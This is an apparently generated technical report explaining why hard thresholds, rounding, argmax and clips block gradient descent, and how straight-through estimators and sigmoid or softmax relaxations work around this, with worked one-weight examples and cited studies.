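# Training through hard thresholds and clips: straight-through estimators, sigmoid relaxations and their side effects

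## Why a hard threshold or clip stops gradient-based training

Most machine-learning models today, especially neural networks, learn by gradient descent. A model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. The direction of each step comes from the derivative of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly.

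Gradient descent runs into trouble when the formula it differentiates contains an operation that cuts, rounds or switches. Engineers round weights to a few levels so that a model runs on cheap hardware, some networks count a feature only when it exceeds a threshold, and some training methods discard an update that falls outside a band. A hard threshold jumps from one value to another at a cut-off and is flat on both sides of the jump. A clip leaves values inside a band unchanged and replaces values outside it with the nearest edge, so it is flat outside the band. Where a function is flat, its derivative is zero, and gradient descent gets no signal through it. Practitioners usually work around this with either a straight-through estimator, which keeps the hard operation but replaces its true derivative with a made-up one, or a relaxation, which replaces the operation with a smooth curve during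 training.

### Gradients as products

Gradient descent repeats one update. For a parameter w, a loss L and a small positive step size η (the learning rate), it is

w ← w − η · dL/dw.

Backpropagation computes dL/dw for all parameters at once by the chain rule of calculus. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, treat a simple network as a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output. With three functions, s₁ = f₁(w), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and s₃ = f₃(s₂), and with the loss ℓ(s₃) at the end, the derivative is

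dL/dw = ℓ′(s₃) · f₃′(s₂) · f₂′(s₁) · f₁′(w).

The forward pass computes and stores s₁, s₂ and s₃. The backward pass then multiplies the factors from left to right, starting at the loss. In a real network the factors are matrices of partial derivatives, but the principle is the same. The whole procedure takes only about twice as much computation as computing the output.

Suppose the four factors are −1, 2, 0.5 and 3. Their product is −3, so the update raises w. If f₂ is flat at s₁, the 0.5 becomes 0, and the product is 0 whatever the other three factors are. Every other parameter that affects the loss only through f₂ also has a zero gradient. Parameters between f₂ and the loss still learn. A network with a hard threshold after every hidden layer (every layer before the last) therefore trains only its final layer, while the earlier layers keep their random starting weights.

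### Steps, rounding, argmax and clips

The basic hard threshold is the Heaviside step H(z). Rounding is a staircase of such steps. Argmax picks the position of the largest entry in a list. For two numbers u₁ and u₂, it amounts to the step H(u₁ − u₂).

| Operation | Definition | Derivative | No derivative at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step H(z) | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 | 0 | z = 0 |
| round(z) | nearest whole number | 0 | halfway points |
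| argmax(u) | a 1 at the largest entry, 0 elsewhere | 0 for every entry | ties |
| clip(z, a, b) | a below a, z from a to b, b above b | 1 inside the band, 0 outside | z = a and z = b |

Conventions differ on the value of H at zero, but the choice doesn't matter here. Blondel and Roulet use 1, while *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5.

The step function, rounding and argmax have zero derivative "almost everywhere", meaning at all but isolated points or ties. In *Torch.round() gradient*, a discussion on the forum of the PyTorch library, a short code snippet differentiates the rounding function at 1.5. PyTorch returns 0 without an error message, even though the derivative does not exist at that halfway point. A programmer who puts a rounding step into a model may notice only that the loss has stopped improving.

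Argmax, which returns the index of the largest entry in a list, has no useful derivative. Max returns the entry itself, so its derivative is 1 with respect to that entry and 0 with respect to the rest. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) uses this distinction to rebuild the Atari game console as a program that gradients can pass through. The program records which option won each hard selection, such as which object is drawn at a given pixel, and sends the gradient back to the winner's value. This gives exact derivatives for colours and graphics bits. It gives none for a moving object's horizontal position, which affects the output only through the selection, so the program needs a smooth substitute there.

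### A weight that never moves

Take a model with one weight, h = H(w − 0.5), a target of 1 and the loss L = ½(h − 1)². Start at w = 0.3. The input to the step is −0.2, so h = 0 and L = 0.5. The derivative is

dL/dw = (h − 1) · H′(w − 0.5) · 1 = (−1) · 0 · 1 = 0.

The update is w ← 0.3 − η · 0 = 0.3, so w stays at 0.3 for any learning rate and any number of updates, although any w above 0.5 would bring the loss to zero. Backpropagation carries the error, the factor −1, back to the step unchanged, but multiplying it by the step's zero derivative gives a zero gradient for w.

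Making the cut-off learnable does not help. If h = H(w − c) and c starts at 0.5, lowering c below 0.3 would solve the problem, but dL/dc = (−1) · 0 · (−1) = 0, so c does not change either. The same happens with a feature gate such as x · H(x − c), which passes x on only when x exceeds c. Above the cut-off, the gate's derivative in x is 1, so the network can learn how large the feature should be, but the derivative in c is still 0, so it cannot learn where the cut-off should be.

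Blondel and Roulet show the general case with an if-else statement, which returns g₁ if a number p is at least zero and g₀ otherwise. Written as one formula, it is H(p) · g₁ + (1 − H(p)) · g₀. Its derivative in p is H′(p) · (g₁ − g₀), which is zero no matter how much better one branch is than the other. The values inside the chosen branch get ordinary gradients. The problem is harder to spot when one parameter affects both the condition and a branch, because backpropagation then returns a nonzero gradient that includes the branch's contribution but omits the condition's. The loss may well fall during training, even though the gradient leaves out the effect of switching branches when the parameter changes.

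### A clip loses only the inputs outside its band

If a clip to the range from 0 to 1 replaces the step, and the target is 0.8, the loss is L = ½(clip(w, 0, 1) − 0.8)². At w = 0.3 the derivative is (0.3 − 0.8) · 1 = −0.5, so gradient descent increases w towards 0.8. At w = 1.4 the output is 1 and the loss is 0.02, but the derivative is 0.2 · 0 = 0. The weight is stuck, as it was with the step, but here only because it started outside the range.

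In practice a weight usually acts on many training examples, and its gradient is an average over them. With a clip, the examples inside the range contribute a correct gradient and the others contribute zero. According to a reply in the same *Torch.round() gradient* discussion, a clip can be useful for learning as long as enough of the input lies inside the range. With a step, every example contributes exactly zero, so the average is zero however many examples there are.

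A clip also differs from a hard cut-off in that its edges can receive a gradient. For an input above the upper edge b, the output equals b, so its derivative with respect to b is 1. A learnable edge therefore gets its gradient only from the inputs clipped to it, which receive no gradient themselves.

### Why the ReLU trains well anyway

The most familiar objection is that the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), became a standard component of deep networks even though it has a kink at zero and is flat for all negative inputs. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, remark that most researchers had thought gradient-based training required smoothness, and that the success of rectifiers casts doubt on this.

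The kink matters little because it is a single point, and software assigns a gradient there. According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *How is gradient calculated?*, the library extends the gradient either by continuity or with a subgradient, which for the ReLU at zero can be any slope between 0 and 1.

The flat half matters more, but a unit that is off for one example is typically on for another, and its weights learn from the examples where it is on. Bengio and colleagues analyze this for a ReLU with random noise added to its input. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the unit switches on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is its input before the noise is added. At a = −3, that is about 5% of the time. The gradients from those occasions can make the unit switch on more often, or less often if being active increased the loss. They concede that an active unit gets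 many chances to switch off while an inactive one gets few chances to switch on, so some units may stay off permanently.

A deeper difference between a ReLU and a step is that adding up the slope over an interval gives the ReLU's total change but not the step's. Between z = −1 and z = 2, the ReLU's slope is 0 over a length of 1 and then 1 over a length of 2. The total is 2, which is how much the function rises, even though the ReLU has no derivative at z = 0. The step's slopes add up to 0 although the function rises by 1, because all of its change happens at the single point where it has no derivative. A clip is like the ReLU in this respect. Paulus and colleagues build theirs from two ReLUs, as clip(x, a, b) = a + relu(x − a) − relu(x − b).

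### Measuring the slope instead of deriving it

One might hope to avoid derivatives by nudging w and watching the loss. The forward-difference estimate is (L(w + δ) − L(w))/δ for a small δ. On a smooth function, Blondel and Roulet show, its error shrinks in proportion to δ until the computer's rounding errors take over. On the one-weight example no such guarantee holds:

- At w = 0.3 with δ = 0.01, both losses are 0.5 and the estimate is 0.
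- At w = 0.3 with δ = 0.25, the nudge crosses the cut-off and the estimate is −2.
- At w = 0.499 with δ = 0.002, it is −250.
- At w = 0.4999 with δ = 0.0002, it is −2,500.

Finite differences estimate the slope by nudging a parameter by a small amount δ and measuring the change in the loss. At a hard threshold, the estimate is zero if the nudge stays on one side of the jump, and grows without limit as δ shrinks if the nudge crosses it. The method also takes too much computation for large models. It needs one evaluation of the loss per parameter plus one more, so a model with a billion parameters would need about a billion forward passes for a single update.

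A variant called simultaneous perturbation needs only two evaluations. It nudges all parameters at once by a random vector z and estimates the slope for parameter i as (L(u + z) − L(u − z))/(2zᵢ), where u is the full list of parameters. Each parameter's estimate therefore also includes the effects of nudging all the others. Bengio and colleagues add that the method is correct on average only as the nudges shrink towards zero, and they doubt that this suits units with all-or-none outputs.

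Bias and variance are the standard terms for such errors. The bias of a gradient estimate is the difference between its average and the true gradient, and its variance measures how much it scatters from one random sample to the next. Suppose the true gradient is −2. An estimate that is −4 half the time and 0 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4. An estimate that is always −1.5 has a bias of 0.5 and no variance. Averaging over more samples reduces the variance but takes more computation and leaves the bias unchanged. A biased estimate may still reduce the loss if it has the right sign.

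The zero gradient that backpropagation returns for a hard step has no variance, and it has no bias as an estimate of the derivative of the loss as written. But it can't train the parameters that feed into the step. Any method that does must follow something other than that derivative, whether a made-up derivative or the gradient of a different loss, such as one averaged over noise.

### Why thresholds went out of use and came back

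Early neural networks consisted of hard thresholds. The perceptron, introduced by Frank Rosenblatt in 1958, was a single layer of them, and its learning rule needed no derivative because the training data included the correct output for each unit. A single layer can only separate classes with a straight cut, so it fails on functions as simple as "one or the other but not both". More layers would fix that, but the training data doesn't include correct outputs for hidden units. *Deep Learning as a Mixed Convex-Combinatorial Optimization Problem* (Friesen and Domingos, 2017) describes how researchers turned to soft units, first the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) and later the ReLU. Backpropagation, described in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams), could train these units. Bengio and colleagues likewise attribute the switch in the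 1980s to the flatness of the threshold.

Threshold networks can be trained without gradients, but the methods scale badly. Friesen and Domingos prove that if some combination of hidden outputs fits the data, trying every combination finds the best network, in time exponential in the number of hidden units. *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions* (Ergen, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) recasts the training of a sufficiently wide two-layer threshold network as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one. The number of operations grows as n^(3r) for n examples whose data matrix has rank r (roughly, the number of independent input features). With 1,000 examples and rank 10, that is about 10⁹⁰ operations. Training takes little compute if the hidden layer has at least n + 2 units and a linear cut can split the examples in every possible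 way, but under these conditions the network can memorise its training set.

Researchers keep returning to hard operations because they save memory and computation. Ergen and colleagues point out that units with only two possible output values need less memory, arithmetic and energy than full-precision ones, and Friesen and Domingos trace the revived interest in thresholds to such low-precision arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues wanted hard gates for conditional computation, in which a gate at exactly 0 lets the computer skip a whole block of the network for that input. A sigmoid gate alone does not allow this, because its output can come close to 0 but never reaches it, so the computer still has to evaluate the block. Bengio and colleagues also mention discrete codes, strings of zeros and ones that serve as keys for looking up similar items in a table.

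## The straight-through estimator keeps the hard forward pass

The straight-through estimator (STE) changes only the backward pass. The model still computes its output with the hard function f, so h = f(z) is the same number in training as in later use. When backpropagation reaches f, the estimator puts 1 in place of the derivative f′(z), which is zero almost everywhere. The chain rule then gives

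dL/dz ≈ dL/dh · 1 = dL/dh.

The straight-through estimator passes the gradient from f's output to its input unchanged, as if f were the identity function. The other factors in the chain rule keep their true values.

### One line of code

Libraries such as PyTorch and JAX derive the backward pass from the formula that the programmer writes for the forward pass. The programmer therefore needs a formula whose value is f(z) but whose derivative is 1. Both libraries have a stop-gradient operation, written sg here, which returns its input unchanged but counts as a constant in the backward pass. With it, one line is enough:

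y = z + sg(f(z) − z).

In the forward pass, the two z's cancel and y equals f(z). In the backward pass, the sg term has derivative 0 and the first z has derivative 1, so dy/dz = 1. JAX's documentation page *Higher-order derivatives* demonstrates this with rounding. At 3.2, the plain and straight-through versions both return 3.0, but the plain gradient is 0 and the straight-through gradient is 1. The JAX code groups the terms as (z − sg(z)) + sg(f(z)) because the first bracket is exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic, while adding z to f(z) − z can leave a tiny rounding error.

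Replacing z with another function s(z) gives y = s(z) + sg(f(z) − s(z)), whose derivative is s′(z). The same line can therefore implement any surrogate derivative.

### The stuck weight moves

In the one-weight model h = H(w − 0.5), with target 1 and loss ½(h − 1)², backpropagation left w at 0.3 forever. With the STE, the gradient at the start is (0 − 1) · 1 · 1 = −1. A step size of 0.15 gives these updates:

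- At w = 0.3, h = 0 and the loss is 0.5. The gradient is −1, so w rises to 0.45.
- At w = 0.45, h and the loss are the same as before. The gradient is still −1, so w rises to 0.60.
- At w = 0.60, h = 1 and the loss is 0. The gradient is (1 − 1) · 1 = 0, so w stays there.

The first update brings no visible improvement, and the whole gain comes when w crosses the cut-off. The gradient would also be −1 at w = −30, because it doesn't depend on the distance to the cut-off. A learnable cut-off c also gets a gradient, +1. If both parameters train, w rises to 0.45 and c falls to 0.35, so the unit switches on after one update.

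### From the perceptron to Hinton's lectures

This update is older than backpropagation. For a unit h = H(w · x) with correct answer t, the perceptron rule of the 1950s is w ← w + η(t − h)x. Gradient descent on the loss ½(h − t)² gives the same rule if we replace the derivative of the step function H with 1. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) therefore traces the STE to the perceptron, and *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (2020) makes the same comparison.

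In a 2012 online course, Geoffrey Hinton described a way to train hidden binary units, which the perceptron rule cannot do. His lecture *Semantic Hashing* covers a network that compresses a document into 30 bits, which serve as a memory address close to those of similar documents. Each code unit computes a probability p with a sigmoid. In the forward pass, it outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The backward pass proceeds as if the unit had output p itself. Hinton credits Alex Krizhevsky with the discovery. In an earlier lecture, *Using noise as a regularizer*, he applies the same trick to ordinary hidden units. He reports that training was considerably slower and the network fit the training data less well, but it did significantly better on test data.

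Hinton's version treats the output as p when computing gradients, so it keeps the sigmoid's derivative, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, instead of using a derivative of 1. Bengio and colleagues, who named the straight-through estimator in 2013, credit Hinton's lecture 15b with the idea of backpropagating through the threshold as if it were the identity. In the course slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 15b is about deep autoencoders, and the binary code units appear in 15d. Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach cite 15d in *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) and derive Hinton's version mathematically, up to a factor of 2. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), some authors use the name "straight-through estimator" for a constant derivative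 of 1 and others for an estimator built on the probabilities of random binary units.

### The 2013 experiment with gated units

Bengio and colleagues compared several estimators on the MNIST handwritten digits. Their network had a layer of 2,000 linear units, each multiplied by its own gate. A side network with 400 hidden units computed the gates from the same image, and a penalty kept each gate active about 10% of the time. During training, each straight-through gate was randomly set to 0 or 1, with a sigmoid giving the probability of a 1. For testing, they replaced the random sampling with a fixed threshold chosen to keep 10% of the gates active.

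The straight-through gates had a test error of 1.39%. Plain rectifier gates, with the same sparsity and ordinary gradients, had 1.60%. Random binary gates trained with an unbiased but noisy estimator had 1.89% and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates than for the rest of the network.

The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the lead over the rectifier is only 21 images, and the table gives one figure per method with no spread across runs. The 50-image lead over the unbiased estimator is more convincing. The rectifier network fitted the training data far more closely than the straight-through network, which matches Hinton's report that random binary units fit worse but generalize better. The network had only one gated layer. Bengio and colleagues mention that such layers could be stacked but did not try it, so the experiment does not show how the estimator behaves when gated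 layers are stacked.

Bengio and colleagues also tried multiplying the gradient by the sigmoid's derivative, as in Hinton's version, and got worse results. Friesen and Domingos suspect that the gradient becomes too small, since the sigmoid's slope is below 1 even at the threshold. For a gate that is open 10% of the time, the factor is typically about 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, which makes the update about eleven times smaller. Bengio and colleagues don't mention raising the learning rate to compensate, so smaller steps may explain part of the difference.

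### Other surrogate derivatives

Researchers have since used many other curves in the backward pass, often still calling the method "straight-through". The table gives each curve's value at z = −0.2, where the one-weight example starts, and at z = 2, well past the threshold. The sigmoid σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Surrogate | Derivative in the backward pass | At z = −0.2 | At z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
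| Identity (the STE proper) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off identity | 1 for −1 ≤ z ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid derivative | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Tanh derivative | 1 − tanh²(z) | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Triangle | 1 + z for −1 ≤ z ≤ 0, 1 − z for 0 < z ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| ReLU derivative | 1 for z > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the one-weight example, the triangle and the identity each switch the unit on after two updates, while the sigmoid derivative takes six. The ReLU derivative never switches it on, because that derivative is zero for every negative input. Some networks combine surrogates. For example, *Hyperbolic Binary Neural Network* (2025) uses the cut-off identity for binary weights and a polynomial-based curve for binary activations (the outputs of units).

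The cut-off identity is the derivative of clip(z, −1, 1). In *Quantized Neural Networks*, Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016) used it to train networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, and they report significantly worse performance without the cut-off. To justify it, they consider a unit that picks +1 or −1 at random, with probabilities that make its average output equal to clip(z, −1, 1). In a wide layer, the randomness of these units largely averages out, so they differentiate the average and ignore the noise.

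The cut-off also keeps inputs from growing without limit. Suppose the target in the one-weight example is 2, which the unit cannot reach. Once h = 1, the identity still gives a gradient of (1 − 2) · 1 = −1, so w grows by 0.15 per update with no effect on the output. After 1,000 updates, w is about 150, and if the target then changed to 0, w would need roughly another 1,000 updates to return to the cut-off. With the cut-off identity, w stops at 1.65.

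However, the cut-off identity gives no gradient to an input beyond the edge, even when the output is wrong. If the target changes to 0 while w is at 1.65, the unit switches off in eight updates with the plain identity, but with the cut-off identity the gradient is 0 and w doesn't change. Friesen and Domingos prefer the tanh derivative because it shrinks with distance from the threshold but never reaches zero.

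Other methods limit the damage by keeping values close to the threshold. Hubara and colleagues clip each stored weight back to the band from −1 to 1 after every update. For activations, they normalize the inputs before the threshold, as does *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026). If the normalized inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, about 32% of them still fall outside the band and contribute no gradient. *Generative Energy-Based Modeling of Binary Data with Hypernetworks* (2026) keeps the plain identity for a network that turns images into binary codes. Its loss includes a small penalty on the squared size of the inputs to the threshold, which limits how large they grow.

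### Is the right sign enough?

A made-up derivative needs some argument for why following it lowers the loss. The informal argument has three steps:

1. Only the sign of a gradient matters, because a small step in the right direction lowers the loss whatever the gradient's size.
2. For a single layer of hard units, the STE has the right sign.
3. Therefore gradient descent with the STE lowers the loss.

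A hard unit's true derivative is zero, so "the right sign" has to refer to how the loss changes when the unit switches. Even then, the first premise holds only for a single parameter's total gradient. Training adds up gradients from many examples, so their sizes matter too. Suppose switching a unit on would raise the loss by 3 on one example and lower it by 1 on another, so the unit should stay off. If the estimates are +0.5 and −1, both signs are right, but the sum is −0.5 and the update pushes the unit towards switching on. With many parameters, descent requires the inner product of the estimated and true gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, to be positive. Friesen and Domingos, whose method gives each hidden unit a target of +1 or −1, found that it worked best when they also weighted each target by the size of the derivative.

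Bengio and colleagues state the second premise without proof. Friesen and Domingos show that only half of it follows when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the unit's output. If, according to the derivative, the loss increases toward the unit's other value, switching would raise the loss. If the loss decreases in that direction, switching may or may not help, because the jump can overshoot the minimum and end at a higher loss.

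The one-weight model shows this with a target of 0.3. The best output is 0, with a loss of 0.045, while an output of 1 has a loss of 0.245. But at h = 0 the estimated gradient is −0.3, which pushes w up until the unit switches on. The gradient is then +0.7 and pushes w back down. The weight keeps crossing the cut-off, with the unit on about 30% of the time and an average loss of about 0.105. The average output matches the target, but the average loss is more than twice what it would be if the unit stayed off.

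A short calculation shows when the error is small. Let the output be s + v · h, where s comes from the other units and v is the weight on this one. Switching h from 0 to 1 changes the squared loss by

v(s − t) + v²/2.

The STE uses only the first term. At v = 1 the neglected term is 0.5, enough to reverse the sign above. At v = 0.01 it is 0.00005 and rarely matters. Hinton similarly says in his lecture on noise that the method is close to correct if each unit contributes little to the units in the layer above. Shekhovtsov and colleagues make this condition precise for networks with random units. They derive a straight-through method for deep networks by replacing differences with linear approximations, which are accurate when many units feed the next layer and flipping any one of them has little effect.

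### Two layers and a wrong sign

Bengio and colleagues concede that the right sign is no longer guaranteed when the gradient passes through more hidden layers. A small example shows why. Let h = H(w − 0.5) feed two more threshold units,

a = H(0.3h − 0.2) and b = H(0.8h − 0.9),

and let the output be y = a − b, with target 1 and loss ½(y − 1)². Only w is trainable, and it starts at 0.3. All three units are off, so y = 0 and the loss is 0.5. If h switched on, the input to a would rise from −0.2 to 0.1 and a would switch on. The input to b would rise from −0.9 to −0.1, so b would stay off. The output would be 1 and the loss zero. So w should increase.

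The STE gives

dL/dh ≈ (−1) · (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.5,

and the update lowers w from 0.3 to 0.225. Every later update lowers it by another 0.075, and the loss stays at 0.5. The signs at a and b are both right, since a should switch on and b should stay off. The error comes from the layer below, where the estimator counts the connection to b at its full weight of 0.8 even though b would not switch. The cut-off identity gives the same wrong sign, because all the inputs lie between −1 and 1.

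In a real network the other parameters train too. If the cut-off of a, which starts at 0.2, were trainable, its gradient would be +1 and two updates would switch a on without any help from h. A gradient with the wrong sign in one place therefore need not stop the network from learning, which may partly explain why deep threshold networks train at all. Friesen and Domingos trained an eight-layer threshold network with the cut-off identity to 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The same network with ReLUs reached 91.2%, though some of that gap comes from the threshold units' coarser outputs and not from the gradients.

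Shekhovtsov and colleagues measured the error in a network with three layers of five random binary units, small enough to compute the exact gradient. Estimators with a large bias sometimes systematically failed to give a descent direction in the first layer. On CIFAR-10, with a much larger network, their straight-through method trained stably, while the cut-off identity diverged in two of three settings. Their units switch at random according to a logistic distribution, which the cut-off identity does not match, so this failure is weak evidence about networks without noise.

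In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy depended on where in the network the straight-through estimator (STE) was used. Accuracy levelled off below about 93% with the identity STE in the hidden layer, but exceeded 98% when only the output layer used the STE and the hidden layer used a different estimator.

Proofs exist for narrow cases, and their results for the identity STE are mixed. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) studies a network with one layer of binary units and shows that in one regime the identity STE is exactly a standard descent method on a different, convex loss. Yin and colleagues also study one threshold layer, but they train the output weights at the same time and average the loss over random inputs, which gives the loss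 a true gradient. In that setting, the identity STE fails to descend near certain local minima, while using the derivative of the ReLU or clipped ReLU instead provably gives descent. So the informal argument's conclusion can fail even without a second threshold layer.

### Learned on/off gates today

Gates like those in the 2013 experiment are still a common use. Ale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Switchable Activation Networks*, attach one to every neuron, or to every channel of an image network, so that the network can skip units an input does not need. For each unit, a learned score z gives a probability p = σ(z). The gate g is 1 if p reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise, and it multiplies the unit's output. The backward pass treats g as if it were p, so

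dL/dz ≈ dL/dg · p(1 − p).

Ale and colleagues call this the straight-through estimator, although it uses the sigmoid derivative, as Hinton's version did. In its simplest form, their loss also includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the p's, so the gradient for each gate becomes (dL/dg + λ) · p(1 − p). The score rises only when opening the gate would reduce the task loss at a rate greater than λ.

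The gate multiplies the unit's output, so the gradient dL/dg contains that output as a factor. Training therefore has to compute the output even when the gate is closed, or the gate receives no gradient that could open it, so the savings in computation come mainly after training. Ale and colleagues also describe a soft mode that multiplies each unit by p during training and applies the hard threshold only afterwards.

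*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) trains binary gates with the same surrogate and a threshold of ½, and adds a penalty for ambiguous gates. In *Learning a Consensus Sub-Network with Polarization Regularization and One Pass Training* (2023), Zhi, Babbar and colleagues use gates to remove whole layers or channels from image networks, with the cut-off identity in the backward pass. They chose the cut-off to prevent a large gradient from leaving a gate permanently open or closed, but it also causes a gate to get stuck once its input has passed the edge. They switched to the Gumbel-softmax, a relaxation with random noise, to compare their method with other pruning methods, because it had performed best in their tests.

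## Sigmoid and softmax relaxations soften the forward pass

A relaxation removes the jump from the model during training. Where the finished model will compute a hard threshold H(z − θ), with cut-off θ, the model in training computes a sigmoid:

σ(β(z − θ)) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(z − θ))).

The factor β sets the sharpness, though many papers divide by a temperature τ instead, which gives the same curve when τ = 1/β. As β grows, the sigmoid approaches the step. The sigmoid's derivative in θ is its derivative in z with the opposite sign, so gradient descent can train the cut-off too. *Trainable Bitwise Soft Quantization for Input Feature Compression* (2026) trains a quantizer's cut-offs this way. Rounding the sigmoid's output to 0 or 1 recovers the hard step at any sharpness, because σ is above ½ exactly when z is above θ.

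The straight-through estimator (STE) keeps the hard threshold's output but makes up a derivative, whereas a relaxation replaces the threshold with a smooth function and uses that function's exact derivative. The two-layer network that the STE updated in the wrong direction computes h = H(w − 0.5), a = H(0.3h − 0.2) and b = H(0.8h − 0.9), and outputs a − b. The target is 1, and w starts at 0.3 but should rise. If sigmoids of sharpness 10 replace all three thresholds, a has a slope of 0.41 in h, while b has a slope of only 0.003 because it is far from its cut-off. The gradient for w is −0.36, so w rises and h switches on. At sharpness 1, the slopes of a and b are 0.07 and 0.19, and w falls. The gradient is still exact, but the network at sharpness 1 is too different from the hard one for its gradient to help.

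A soft forward pass also avoids a problem that Paulus and colleagues describe with surrogate derivatives. If x and y are both negative in the product relu(x) · relu(y), and each factor has its own surrogate, the product rule multiplies each surrogate derivative by the other factor's hard value, which is 0, so the gradient still vanishes. Softening the product as a whole fixes this. Paulus and colleagues still see a use for hard forward passes, since a softened physics simulator may compute impossible motions.

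### Sharper curves have steeper but narrower slopes

The derivative of the relaxed threshold is

βσ(1 − σ), with σ evaluated at β(z − θ).

The sigmoid's derivative peaks at β/4 at the cut-off and falls to half that height at a distance of about 1.76/β. The area under it is always 1, the height of the step, so raising the sharpness β concentrates the same total slope in a narrower band.

| Distance from the cut-off | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
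|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00045 | about 10⁻⁴² |

Increasing the sigmoid's sharpness brings its output closer to the hard step's, but it also brings back the vanishing gradient that the relaxation was meant to fix. At 0.1 above the cut-off, where the hard step gives 1, the sigmoid gives 0.52 at sharpness 1, 0.73 at sharpness 10 and 0.99995 at sharpness 100.

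In the one-weight example, w starts at 0.3, the cut-off is 0.5, the target is 1 and the step size is 0.15. The weight crosses the cut-off after 11 updates at sharpness 1, after 2 at sharpness 10 and after about 320,000 at sharpness 100.

For an input at distance d from the cut-off, the sigmoid's slope is largest when the sharpness β is about 1.54/d. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* reports measurements from a program that keeps the hard picture in the forward pass and uses a sigmoid only for the gradient of a moving object's position. Among the sharpness values tried, the gradient was strongest at about β = 6. The peak gradient was 53% as large at β = 2 and 15% as large at β = 20. The formula for the sigmoid's slope gives 54% and 13% for an object 0.26 from its cut-off, so it accounts for nearly all of the change in gradient with sharpness.

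A training set contains inputs at many distances from the threshold, and no single β suits them all. The right range also depends on the units of z. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) replaces logical conditions on a simulated system with sigmoids. A standard sigmoid worked with little tuning because lengths were in centimetres and the curve makes most of its transition within about 10 cm. In metres, the same curve would have needed a sharpness of 100.

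### Smooth clips and smooth staircases

The area under the hard step, from far left up to x, is max(0, x), which is the ReLU. The same area under the sigmoid gives a soft ReLU called the softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), whose derivative is σ(βx). Since a clip is a difference of two ReLUs, Paulus and colleagues get a smooth clip by softening both:

clip(x, a, b) ≈ a + softplus(x − a) − softplus(x − b).

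The smooth clip's derivative is σ(β(x − a)) − σ(β(x − b)), which is positive everywhere. For the weight that was stuck at 1.4, outside a clip to the range from 0 to 1, the smooth clip at sharpness 10 outputs 0.998 and has a slope of 0.018, so the weight slowly moves back. At sharpness 2 the slope is 0.25, but the output is 0.84 instead of 1.

The difference of sigmoids in that derivative is also a soft test of whether x lies between a and b. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), a paper on predicting events with learned rules, uses a soft interval test that becomes a hard test as the temperature falls to zero.

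Another option is to keep the clip piecewise linear but give its flat parts a small slope. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits a network into components and gates each one, uses a slope of 0.01. In the forward pass, the gates have this slope only below 0, because a component that doesn't affect the output can be multiplied by a negative number without harm, while one that matters can't be multiplied by more than 1.

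Rounding is a staircase, so its relaxation is a sum of sigmoids with cut-offs at the halfway points. At x = 1.3 the sum behaves as follows:

- At sharpness 2, the output is 1.30 and the slope is 1.00. The staircase has flattened into a straight line, which gives the STE's gradient but no longer rounds anything.
- At sharpness 10, the output is 1.12 and the slope is 1.05.
- At sharpness 100, the output is 1.00 and the slope is 0.0000002.

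*Quantization Networks* (2019) trains low-precision networks with sums of sigmoids that start close to a straight line and sharpen during training. (Its "temperature" multiplies the input, so it corresponds to what this report calls sharpness.) *Differentiable Soft Quantization* (2019) builds the staircase from pieces of tanh, a rescaled sigmoid. *On-chip probabilistic inference for charged-particle tracking at the sensor edge* (2026) uses a sum of sigmoids only in the backward pass, to learn the cut-offs at which a particle sensor digitizes its signal. Gradient descent could push the cut-offs out of order, so the method learns the gaps between them and keeps those gaps positive.

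### Softmax in place of argmax

Softmax turns a list of numbers u into positive shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

For two numbers, the first softmax output at temperature τ is σ((u₁ − u₂)/τ), the relaxed version of the step H(u₁ − u₂). For the list 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, argmax gives 0, 0, 1, while softmax gives 0.23, 0.31, 0.46 at temperature 1 and 0.001, 0.018, 0.981 at temperature 0.1. A program that uses the softmax outputs to look up the largest entry gets a weighted average of the list instead of 0.8. The average is 0.52 at temperature 1 and 0.79 at temperature 0.1.

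The derivative of pᵢ with respect to its own input is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/τ, which has the same form as the sigmoid's. It approaches zero as one entry comes to dominate.

### The Gumbel-softmax draws a soft random category

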